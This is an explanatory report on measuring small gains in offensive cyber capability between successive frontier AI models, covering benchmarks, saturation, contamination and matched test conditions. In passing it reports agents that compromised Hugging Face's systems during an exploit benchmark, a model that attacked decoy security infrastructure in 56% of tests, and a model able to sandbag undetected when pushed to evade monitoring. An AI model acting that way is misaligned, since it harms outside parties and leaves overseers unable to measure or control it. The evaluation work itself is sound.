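# Measuring small gains in offensive cyber capability between successive frontier AI models

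## What is compared, and why small differences matter

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into computer systems, which involves finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them, and moving through someone else's network. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have gained much of this ability in a short time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, has tracked the change since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, could carry out a multi-stage attack on a vulnerable network by itself.

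When a developer finishes a new model, evaluators give it hacking tasks and compare its results with those of its predecessor, usually the previous release in the same family. The capability difference is the new model's result minus the predecessor's on the same tasks under the same conditions. This difference is often small, but decisions about who may use the new model, and with what restrictions, still depend partly on it.

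### How a language model carries out an attack

A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To attack a computer, it needs a scaffold (some evaluators say "harness"), software that connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. The scaffold first gives the model a description of the task and a list of tools, typically including a command line on a machine inside the test environment. The model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the text the model reads next. A model might scan a target for open services in its first step, try a default password in its tenth and write a small attack program in its fortieth. The loop ends when the model succeeds, gives up or uses up its token budget.

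Tokens are the words and word fragments a model reads and writes, and the token budget caps how many it may use in one attempt. In the Mythos Preview tests, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for easier puzzles, 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for attacks on simulated networks, where the model's performance was still rising at the limit. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that in late 2024 the best available scaffolds raised average success on a set of software engineering tasks by almost 40% over a basic one. A score therefore reflects the scaffold and token budget as well as the model, and a change in either can look like a change in the model.

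An attempt is one complete run of the loop. A model's output is partly random, so two attempts at the same task can go differently, and an early mistake may make the whole attempt fail. For instance, Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in three of ten attempts. Evaluators therefore repeat each task.

### Kinds of test

The simplest kind is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained puzzle like those in human hacking competitions. The evaluator hides a string of characters, the flag, in a target system, and the model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Grading takes no judgement because the model either submits the right string or does not. AISI sorts its CTFs by difficulty, from tasks for technical non-experts to tasks that typically require more than ten years of professional experience. Even the hardest CTFs test particular skills in isolation.

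Other tests use flaws from real software. In a reproduction test, the evaluator gives the model a program with a publicly known vulnerability and checks whether the model can produce an input that triggers it. CyberMaterial, a security news site, describes the benchmark CyberGym as a test of this ability.

An input that crashes a program does not necessarily give an attacker control of the machine. Exploit-writing tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, ideally one that lets the attacker run any code on the target. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one such test, ExploitBench. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that material about the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. The flaws were in V8,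 the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. With 20 tasks and one attempt at each, a single task is worth five percentage points.

The discovery of previously unknown flaws, which security researchers call zero-days, is the hardest capability to test in a repeatable way. OpenAI had experts work with GPT-6 Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks, including one that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. This test is closer to what a capable attacker does than any puzzle, but it measures small differences poorly. It has no answer key or fixed number of tasks, and once someone reports a flaw, it no longer counts as unknown when the next model is tested.

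Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model must chain many steps together. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over an entire company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Evaluators can count full solutions or the steps a model completes. The step count gives some information even about models that never finish. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

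### Two ways to count success

Most of these tests record how many times the model succeeded at each task. Two common summaries of the results are the success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks, and the share of tasks that the model solved at least once. An invented example with five tasks and five attempts at each shows how far the two can differ.

| Task | Predecessor | New model | Difference (percentage points) |
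|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −40 |
| C | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | −60 |
| D | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | +60 |
| E | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | +40 |
| Success rate | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Solved at least once | 3 of 5 tasks | 4 of 5 tasks | +20 |

The two models have the same success rate, but the new model solved two tasks, D and E, that the predecessor never solved, and failed on one that the predecessor usually solved. If D and E require a skill that matters in real attacks, such as breaking out of a browser's protective sandbox, the average does not show the most important result in the table. That result may also be luck. A model with a true 20% chance of solving task E on each attempt would fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), so the predecessor's zero is weak evidence that it cannot do the task.

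A "solved at least once" score is sensitive to the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 20%, this is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. An evaluator who gave the predecessor five attempts and the new model ten would find a gain even if both models had the same success rate per attempt. Whether this score or the success rate per attempt is more useful depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry in private against a copy of the target software needs only one success, whereas an intruder whose first failure raises the alarm depends on the success rate per attempt.

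### Why small steps are common

Anthropic and OpenAI released new versions of their strongest models at short intervals through most of 2026. Anthropic's line began with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) followed on 9 June, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Version 5.1, whose release TechSpot reported, came between them. The site 4o4-ai was describing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 25 April. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reported a limited first release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 June in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

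| Model | Release in 2026 | Weeks since predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | between June and November | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 22 since version 5, over two releases |
| GPT-5.5 | by 25 April | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by 30 June | about 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | about 9 |
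| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | about 11 |

Deciding which model counts as the predecessor takes some judgement. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol because no earlier Astra was on the market. It then scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, so GPT-6 Astra became the comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra.

AISI's *Trends Report* estimated that the length of cyber task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it would grow by roughly 20% in nine weeks. Four such gains amount to a doubling, but an evaluator who compares each model only with the previous release could dismiss every one as minor. The estimate is based on models up to mid-2025, and AISI presented eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the true pace may well be faster.

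Developers' own descriptions partly support this. Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5 would be "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. The CyberGym score of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work, rose from 81.8% in preview to 85.6% after an update, according to CyberMaterial. But models that come out close together can also differ a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, which came out about nine weeks later, solved it in every run that it completed.

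### Better, by how much, and so what

People who commission a comparison may want to know whether the new model is better at all, how much better it is, or whether the gain changes what anyone should do. The answers to these questions can point to different conclusions, as they did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

It and GPT-6 Astra both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, so the number of solutions could not show whether either was stronger. Rojas reports that the newer model scored 22 points higher on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at writing exploits, but the size of the improvement is harder to interpret because 22 points on a particular set of browser flaws do not convert into a number of additional break-ins.

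Both models already met the capability threshold that OpenAI's safety policy labels Critical, so the gain did not move the new model into another category, but OpenAI still cited it as a reason for tighter safeguards. A much smaller gain could have mattered more if it had moved a model from just below a threshold to just above it. Developers also sometimes act before they have a firm measurement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities in the coming Astra model, and it then delayed parts of the model's development and release.

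### Capability, propensity and the product

Capability is what a model can do when somebody makes a serious effort to draw it out, while propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose, and the two can move in opposite directions. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from an exploit-writing evaluation called ExploitGym and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. The idea came from a real incident in which agents running ExploitGym compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the decoys in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI describes as considerably stronger at hacking, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against reading too much into a rate of zero, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

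Propensity can also distort a measurement of capability. A model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, looks weaker than it is. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The *Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found no evidence of models sandbagging spontaneously.

The product customers use also differs from the underlying model because developers add safeguards: training to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and access rules. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about cybersecurity and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 made no progress in Anthropic's cyber evaluations when the classifiers were set to block such requests outright. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, with those safeguards lifted for approved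 organisations, to have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world. Comparing Fable 5 with an unguarded predecessor would therefore have shown a collapse in hacking ability, even though the underlying model had, if anything, slightly improved.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. In August it offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's published exploit-writing results for GPT-6 Astra reflect the access that approved defenders get, not the default settings.

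An evaluator who wants to measure the capability difference should test both models with safeguards off. AISI did so on Zero Energy, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect public deployment. Tests with safeguards on are equally practical and show how much help an ordinary user could get, but their results apply only while the safeguards hold. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. If safeguards might fail, or if someone might steal the model, evaluators still need to know what it can do without them.

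### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing and do it first. They can switch safeguards off, pay for large token budgets and examine unfinished versions. They publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. They also have a commercial interest in what the results allow them to do, which is one reason for outside tests.

Some of those come from government institutes. AISI, part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years, partly on tasks whose details it keeps secret. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Private contractors such as the security company Irregular also build and run cyber evaluations for developers.

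Each of these testers uses its own tasks, scaffolds and budgets, so a difference between two testers' figures may not reflect any difference between the models. Scores listed under the same benchmark name can also come from different tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a table of CyScenarioBench scores for the company's own models and for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, with a footnote that each company's scores come from different tasks. A reader can use that table to compare Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1, but not with OpenAI's model.

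## Choosing tasks that can tell the two models apart

A comparison can detect a gain only on tasks where the two models have different chances of success. If both models always solve a task or both always fail it, repeating it does not help the evaluator decide which is stronger. Finding tasks of the right difficulty has become hard because some tests now become too easy within months of publication.

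### Why half-solved tasks are the most useful

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt. When the model improves, p rises more if it started near 0.5 than if it started near 0 or 1. Results are also noisiest at p = 0.5, because one attempt, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, has variance p(1 − p). The larger rise more than makes up for the extra noise.

The table is based on the assumption that the new model's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are twice its predecessor's on every task.

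| Predecessor's success rate | p(1 − p) | New model's success rate | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 9.5% | +4.5 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 66.7% | +16.7 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 97.4% | +2.4 |

The same improvement produces a difference almost seven times as large in the middle row as in the last. For small improvements of this kind, the information in each attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), a standard result in the theory of educational testing. An evaluator would therefore need about five times as many attempts to measure a small gain equally well on tasks the model solves 5% or 95% of the time as on tasks it solves half the time.

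A new model sometimes acquires a skill that takes it from no chance to a good chance on certain tasks, rather than improving a little on everything, so an evaluator should include some tasks that the predecessor never solves. The evaluator should also include a few that the predecessor always solves, because a failure there would show that the new model had become worse or that the test setup was broken.

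A large improvement can look small when nearly all the tasks are too easy or too hard for both models. In a suite of 100 tasks, for example, both models might always solve 60 and never solve 30. If the success rate on the remaining ten rises from 40% to 70%, the overall score rises by only three points. The same improvement on 50 tasks would raise it by 15 points. To interpret a three-point gain, a reader needs to know how many of the tasks could have shown a difference between the models.

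Something like this happened in June 2026, when OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compares it with GPT-5.5 on three tests:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 81.8% | 85.6% | +3.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | 63.1% | 69.8% | +6.7 |
| ExploitGym | 25.95% | 39.5% | +13.6 |

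(CyberMaterial attributed the 81.8% to the preview of the Cyber version.) The tests measure different skills, so the gains need not match. But anyone who looked only at CyberGym, which had the least room for improvement, would have called the update minor.

### How models outgrew the older tests

A test is saturated when models score so near the maximum that their scores no longer separate them. Cybench, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2024, became saturated in about two years. It consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from human competitions, and the best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of them without hints. In 2026 Anthropic stated that Cybench no longer tracked progress, and it did not include Cybench among the five capability evaluations it reported for a later model, Claude Opus 5.

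Other tests have also been saturated or retired. Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks, according to *Section 3*, a third party's summary of the model's system card. OpenAI retired its internal CTFs and another benchmark, CVE-Bench, before it assessed GPT-6 Astra. Keeping tasks private does not prevent saturation. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated the company's own evaluations, including those it rated as hard.

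Saturation also hid a large difference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them. The two models therefore looked similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The gap became clear once researchers released ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

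CyberGym and these two newer tests differ in how far the model has to get.

*CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects. In the main version, the model receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must reproduce the flaw. Harder versions give the model less information, and in the hardest it must find flaws on its own.

*ExploitBench* (2026), by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University, continues past the point where CyberGym stops. It uses 41 repaired flaws in Chrome's V8 software and divides exploitation into 16 steps that a program can check. The early steps are reaching the faulty code and causing a crash. Later ones include reading and writing memory that should be off limits, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses. Partial credit makes a hard test more sensitive because two models that both fail to finish can still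 differ in how far they got. OpenAI gave each model five attempts per flaw and counted the distinct steps it demonstrated, with full marks if any attempt completed the last step.

*ExploitGym* (2026) gives no partial credit but covers more kinds of software. Its original 898 tasks come from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that triggers a flaw and has to turn it into an attack that retrieves a flag. A second AI model then checks that the attack used the intended flaw.

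The highest scores in the developers' announcements of June and September 2026 show how unevenly these tests have aged.

| Test | Highest score | Model | Can it still separate the strongest models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 85.6% | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Barely |
| ExploitBench | 100% | GPT-6 Astra | No |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | GPT-6 Astra | Yes |

ExploitBench became saturated in less than four months. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had reached the last step on 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model reached it even once with the standard scaffold. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%, so the 21.5-point difference between them was the largest the test could have shown.

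A test can also saturate well below 100% if some tasks are broken or the grading is wrong. OpenAI found that the public grader of SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in JavaScript software, could not always identify which part of the code had caused a crash. These errors capped the score, and OpenAI had to improve the grader before it could trust comparisons between high scores. A CyberGym score of 85% may likewise be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

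### FrontierCyber: real systems with no known answer

Every test so far relies on flaws that somebody has already found. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes an attempt to measure, in a repeatable way, how well models find new ones. The company sets up real phones, routers, databases and other software, with their normal defences where the test environment allows. It plants no flaws and does not tell the model where to look.

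Each challenge specifies the system, the objective and the starting position. On a phone, for example, the model might control an app with no special permissions and have to copy a file from the Downloads folder. In another challenge, it must build a website that runs the attacker's code when a browser opens it. The model may take any route, but to succeed it must retrieve a hidden value that the system reveals only when the attack has worked. A minority of challenges use old software versions with known flaws, and Irregular labels these separately because they do not test the model's ability to discover flaws.

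The company also records partial progress. In one setup, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone that the model can reach only through the browser. A browser has no legitimate way to list other apps, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a flaw, even if it never completes the objective.

The designer of a task with a planted flaw knows how hard it is, but nobody knows the difficulty of these challenges in advance. Irregular therefore predicts it before any model runs and sorts the challenges into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It bases the predictions on factors such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, how often flaws have turned up in it, the attacker's starting access and the number of flaws an attack would probably need to combine. Afterwards, Irregular checks the predictions against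 the models' results.

Comparisons over time are difficult because real systems change. A software update may block a route that one model used, or a newly published flaw may give the next model an easier one. Irregular therefore freezes the challenges, software versions and scoring rules in a benchmark snapshot, and compares models only when it runs them on the same snapshot at the same time. Even a frozen snapshot can get easier as people publish flaws in the software it contains. In its earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol, Irregular counted 19 solutions out of 197 challenges, which should not be compared with results from a later snapshot.

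Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the new model with GPT-5.6 Sol on a snapshot of 226 challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | +49 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | +15 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | +22 |
| Elite (7 challenges) | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The predicted difficulty of the challenges had little to do with their actual difficulty for GPT-5.6 Sol, which did about equally well on those labelled Easy, Medium and Hard. Chance could explain the slight rise from 14% to 17%. If the three bands are of similar size, each has about 73 challenges, and a rate near 15% has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way. A steep fall, say from 40% on Easy to 5% on Hard, would still have been clear.

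One likely reason is that the prediction estimates how hard it would be to find a way in, when nobody knows whether one exists. An Easy challenge is impossible if the software has no flaw within the attacker's reach, and a careless recent change can make a Hard one quick to solve. The labels still have some predictive value, since GPT-6 Astra did far better on Easy challenges than on the rest, but it also did better on Hard than on Medium.

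The Elite result is weaker evidence than it looks. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, GPT-5.6 Sol would still have had about a 27% chance of failing all seven (0.83 to the seventh power). GPT-6 Astra would have had a 3% chance, so its failures do suggest that the Elite challenges are harder, although seven challenges are a small sample for judging a model's limits.

Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty level it can reach. By that definition the two models are equal, since both solved Hard challenges and neither solved an Elite one, even though GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges overall. Irregular recommends judging a model across the whole suite because any single difficulty prediction may be wrong. The rise from 34 to 86 solved challenges is the firmest finding because it does not depend on the difficulty labels. Its size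 still depends on the mix of challenges, and a suite with more Easy ones would have shown a larger gain.

Another drawback of FrontierCyber for measuring small differences is that its highest possible score is unknown, because some challenges may have no solution. An evaluator cannot tell whether a model that scores 63% on Easy challenges could still improve a lot or has already solved nearly all the solvable ones.

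### When the average conceals the pattern

Irregular also ran both models on its Atomic suite, which has 22 short tasks in three areas. One area is evasion, which means avoiding detection by security and monitoring tools.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% | +6 |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% | +15 |
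| Evasion | 51% | 52% | +1 |

The simple average of the three areas rose by about seven points, from 77% to 84%. That figure alone doesn't show that exploitation improved by twice as much and evasion hardly at all. An attacker working on a private copy of some software cares about exploitation, while one inside a closely watched company network also needs evasion.

GPT-6 Astra reached the maximum score in two of the three areas, so its real gains there are at least the measured six and 15 points. In evasion, the lack of change is weaker evidence that the models are equal than the scores near 50% suggest. A test should be most sensitive when each task has a success rate near 50%, but an average near 50% can also come from a mix of very easy and very hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once and succeeded on every attempt in the other two areas, so both of the tasks it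 never solved must be evasion tasks. Its 52% evasion score therefore combines two tasks it never solved with others it solved, on average, more than half the time. If most evasion tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%, the suite could easily miss a real gain.

### Choosing tasks after seeing results

An evaluator who wants tasks of medium difficulty has to find out how the predecessor does on them, but using those results to select tasks can create a false gain. Suppose that both models have a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. The evaluator gives the predecessor one attempt at each, keeps the 50 or so tasks that it fails, and runs the new model on those. The new model solves about 25, so the success rate appears to rise from 0% to 50%, although both models are equally likely to solve each task.

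Evaluators can avoid this false gain by using one set of attempts to choose the tasks and then running both models again. On the new attempts, the predecessor would also solve about half of the tasks it had "failed". Fresh attempts are not enough if the tasks were built around the predecessor's weaknesses. OpenAI notes this problem in a test of jailbreak resistance, where the prompts came from AI attackers instructed to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models could be expected to score low. Hacking tasks built around one model's known mistakes would favour its successor in the same way. Using an older third model to select tasks avoids some of this bias.

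A milder version of the problem arises when the evaluator decides which part of a suite to emphasise. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of the 22 targets in OpenAI's internal Sandbox Bench and GPT-6 Astra broke ten, a gain of 41 percentage points. The gain was 60 points on the five runtimes (programs that execute other code) and 33 points on the three proxies (which control network traffic). OpenAI published all the categories, but someone choosing a headline figure after seeing the results could have picked any of these numbers.

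Removing a task late is sometimes justified, for instance if its server crashed or its flag was visible from the start. Whoever decides whether to remove it should not know which model solved it, and the report should give the result with and without the task.

### Public solutions and held-out tasks

Many of the flaws in these benchmarks have public explanations, repairs or complete exploits, so a model that saw this material in training can succeed partly from memory. OpenAI found an example on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the 2023 V8 flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw, made public in 2024, and used that one to take control.

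However, success on an old flaw does not prove recall. Mythos Preview built an exploit for the same 2023 flaw that was more reliable than the publicly known ones. According to Cheng and colleagues, Lee said that no public information on the technique existed, though Lee had privately discussed a similar plan with the developer of an earlier exploit and dismissed it as too complex.

Contamination is a particular danger when the difference between models is small, because it may not affect both equally. The newer model usually has more recent training data, which may include solutions published after the predecessor's data ended. It can then score higher on an unchanged test without being better at hacking.

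To limit this, Irregular keeps the design of its Atomic tasks private and avoids overlap with public challenges (*Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*). But outsiders cannot inspect private tasks and have to trust the company's account of them. Evaluators can also use only flaws that became public after the training data of both models ended. Cheng and colleagues did this with 12 attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), and OpenAI did it with its 20 recent V8 flaws. These test sets are small because few suitable flaws become public in any period of a few months.

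OpenAI's scores fell sharply when the tasks changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the recent flaws, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original ExploitBench. Memory can't be assumed to explain the whole drop, because OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution, while the original score gives credit for earlier steps. The recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. The new set clearly left room for higher scores, which made it possible to measure the 22-point gain that GPT-6.2 Astra later made.

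Fresh tasks can still leak around the time of a test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a challenge in which the model had to escape from a sandbox. In the software's public code repository, the model found a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. It correctly guessed that the installed version still had the flaw, and it completed the challenge within five hours of the fix's publication. This ability is worrying because real attackers can do the same, but it is different from discovering an unknown flaw. If the predecessor had taken the same challenge a day earlier, it would have faced a harder task because the fix was not yet public.

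### What to fix before testing

An evaluator should write down the following before running either model on the final tasks:

- The exact snapshot. ExploitGym's original version had 898 tasks, but OpenAI used an update with 869 that also keeps the model offline, so results from the two versions do not belong in one comparison.
- How tasks get into the suite and what would justify removing one. If the predecessor's results guide the selection, those attempts should not count towards its score.
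- What counts as success. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags on ExploitGym, but only 157 through the intended flaw. For the older Claude Opus 4.6 the figures were 36 and 15, so the gain is 190 tasks by one rule and 142 by the other.
- Which summary is the main result. On SRE-Bench, where models work out how a program functions without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The four-attempt score is already saturated, while the single-attempt score can still register some improvement.
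- Which skills to report separately, and how much weight each has in any average.
- The date after which a flaw must have become public, and whether the model may use the internet during the test.
- How many tasks the predecessor should solve sometimes, as opposed to always or never. A short trial run can check this, and would have ruled out Zero Energy for comparing the two Astra models.

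## Testing both models under the same conditions

Once the tasks are settled, the evaluator has to test both models on them under the same conditions. In some recent reports, one model's score changed between two rounds of testing by more than the difference in scores between two generations of models.

### One model, measured twice

Irregular has published two sets of results for GPT-5.6 Sol. Around the model's release in the summer of 2026, Irregular compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, and judged it slightly stronger. By September, Irregular had tested it again, this time as the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. These are the average success rates on the 22 tasks of the Atomic suite:

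| Area | GPT-5.5, first round | GPT-5.6 Sol, first round | GPT-5.6 Sol, second round | GPT-6 Astra, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

In the first round, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within two points of each other in every area. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores then fell by four, six and five points between the rounds. Comparing GPT-5.5's first-round scores with GPT-5.6 Sol's second-round scores would therefore make the newer model look three to seven points weaker. Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol's first-round scores would reduce the apparent gain in exploitation from 15 points to nine and turn a one-point gain in evasion into a four-point loss.

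Irregular gives no reason for the fall. Chance may have played a part, since 22 tasks is a small set and neither report states how many attempts each model had. All three areas moved in the same direction, but chance alone would produce that one time in four. Some conditions also changed, or may have:

- Internet access. In at least one first-round run, GPT-5.6 Sol could read a public code repository. OpenAI states that Irregular ran the second round without public internet access. A model that cannot look up documentation or download tools may do worse.
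- Model version. OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August but kept the July version in its coding tool Codex, so one name covers two models. Irregular does not state which one it tested in the second round.
- Tasks or attempts. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 tasks at least once in the first round, while the generally stronger GPT-6 Astra solved only 20 in the second. Fewer attempts or altered evasion tasks would explain this, although GPT-6 Astra may simply be worse at those two tasks.

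The change to CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, is easier to reconstruct. GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of 11 scenarios in the first round and six of ten in the second, and its average success rate went from 28% to 27%. Both results could have changed without any change in the model if Irregular dropped one scenario that the model had solved in roughly 40% of its attempts (11 × 0.28 − 10 × 0.27 = 0.38).

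Scores can also rise on a second measurement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's result for GPT-5.5 on expert-level CTFs as 71.4%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives AISI's result for the same model as 85.0%, with a margin of error of 11.6 points, and lists 95.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the older figure, the gain between the models would be almost 24 points instead of ten. Mythos Preview's score on AISI's expert tasks fell, from the 73% AISI first published to 68.6% in Digital Watch's account. Because one model's score rose and the other's fell, no single correction would bring old scores into line with new ones.

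Whenever evaluators test a new model, they should therefore rerun its predecessor on the same tasks at about the same time. Irregular did this for GPT-6 Astra, so its comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is usable despite the unexplained shift. The extra cost is modest for many suites. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at around $10 for late-2025 models. At that price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500.

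If the predecessor is no longer available, the evaluator can rerun another model from the earlier round and see how much its score has changed. This check is weaker because a change in conditions may affect some models more than others.

### Which way a mismatch pushes the result

The table lists the mismatches that are most likely in practice. If the mismatch runs the other way, so does the error.

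| Condition | Likely mismatch | Measured gain is |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark snapshot | New model takes the tasks later, after solutions have become public | Too large |
| Scaffold | New model gets a more recent scaffold | Usually too large |
| Tools | Only the new model can go online or install software | Too large |
| Token budget or time limit | New model gets more | Too large |
| Reasoning effort | New model runs at its highest setting, predecessor at its default | Too large |
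| Number of attempts | New model gets more, and one success is enough | Too large |
| Model version | Developer has improved the predecessor since its release | Too small |
| Safeguards | On for the new model, off for the predecessor | Too small |
| Refusals | New model refuses more often, and refusals count as failures | Too small |
| Crashes | New model's runs last longer and crash more often, and crashes count as failures | Too small |
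| Cheating | New model cheats more often, and cheating counts as success | Too large |

The version tested can affect the result, even before a model's release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview and reported that the newer one completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the older one.

Both models also need to be scored by the same rule. When OpenAI reported ExploitBench results in July, it did not yet give full marks for completing the last step. A model that demonstrated 12 of the 16 steps for a flaw, including the last, would have scored 75% on that flaw in July and 100% in September. OpenAI notes that its changes to the scoring and the test infrastructure raised scores slightly overall, so GPT-5.6 Sol's July score is not a fair baseline for GPT-6 Astra.

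### The same scaffold, or the best one for each model

Changing the scaffold can substantially change a model's score. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 for the security company Endor Labs on 200 programming tasks from real projects. The model had to write missing code, and a solution counted as secure only if it worked and passed hidden security tests. Fable 5 produced secure solutions to 19.0% of the tasks with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 29% with another company's scaffold, Cursor.

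In one task, for example, Claude Code rejected the model's first draft because the model had not opened the file it was about to overwrite. When the model rewrote the code, it left out a security check that the first draft had contained.

The choice of scaffold also decided which of two models came out ahead:

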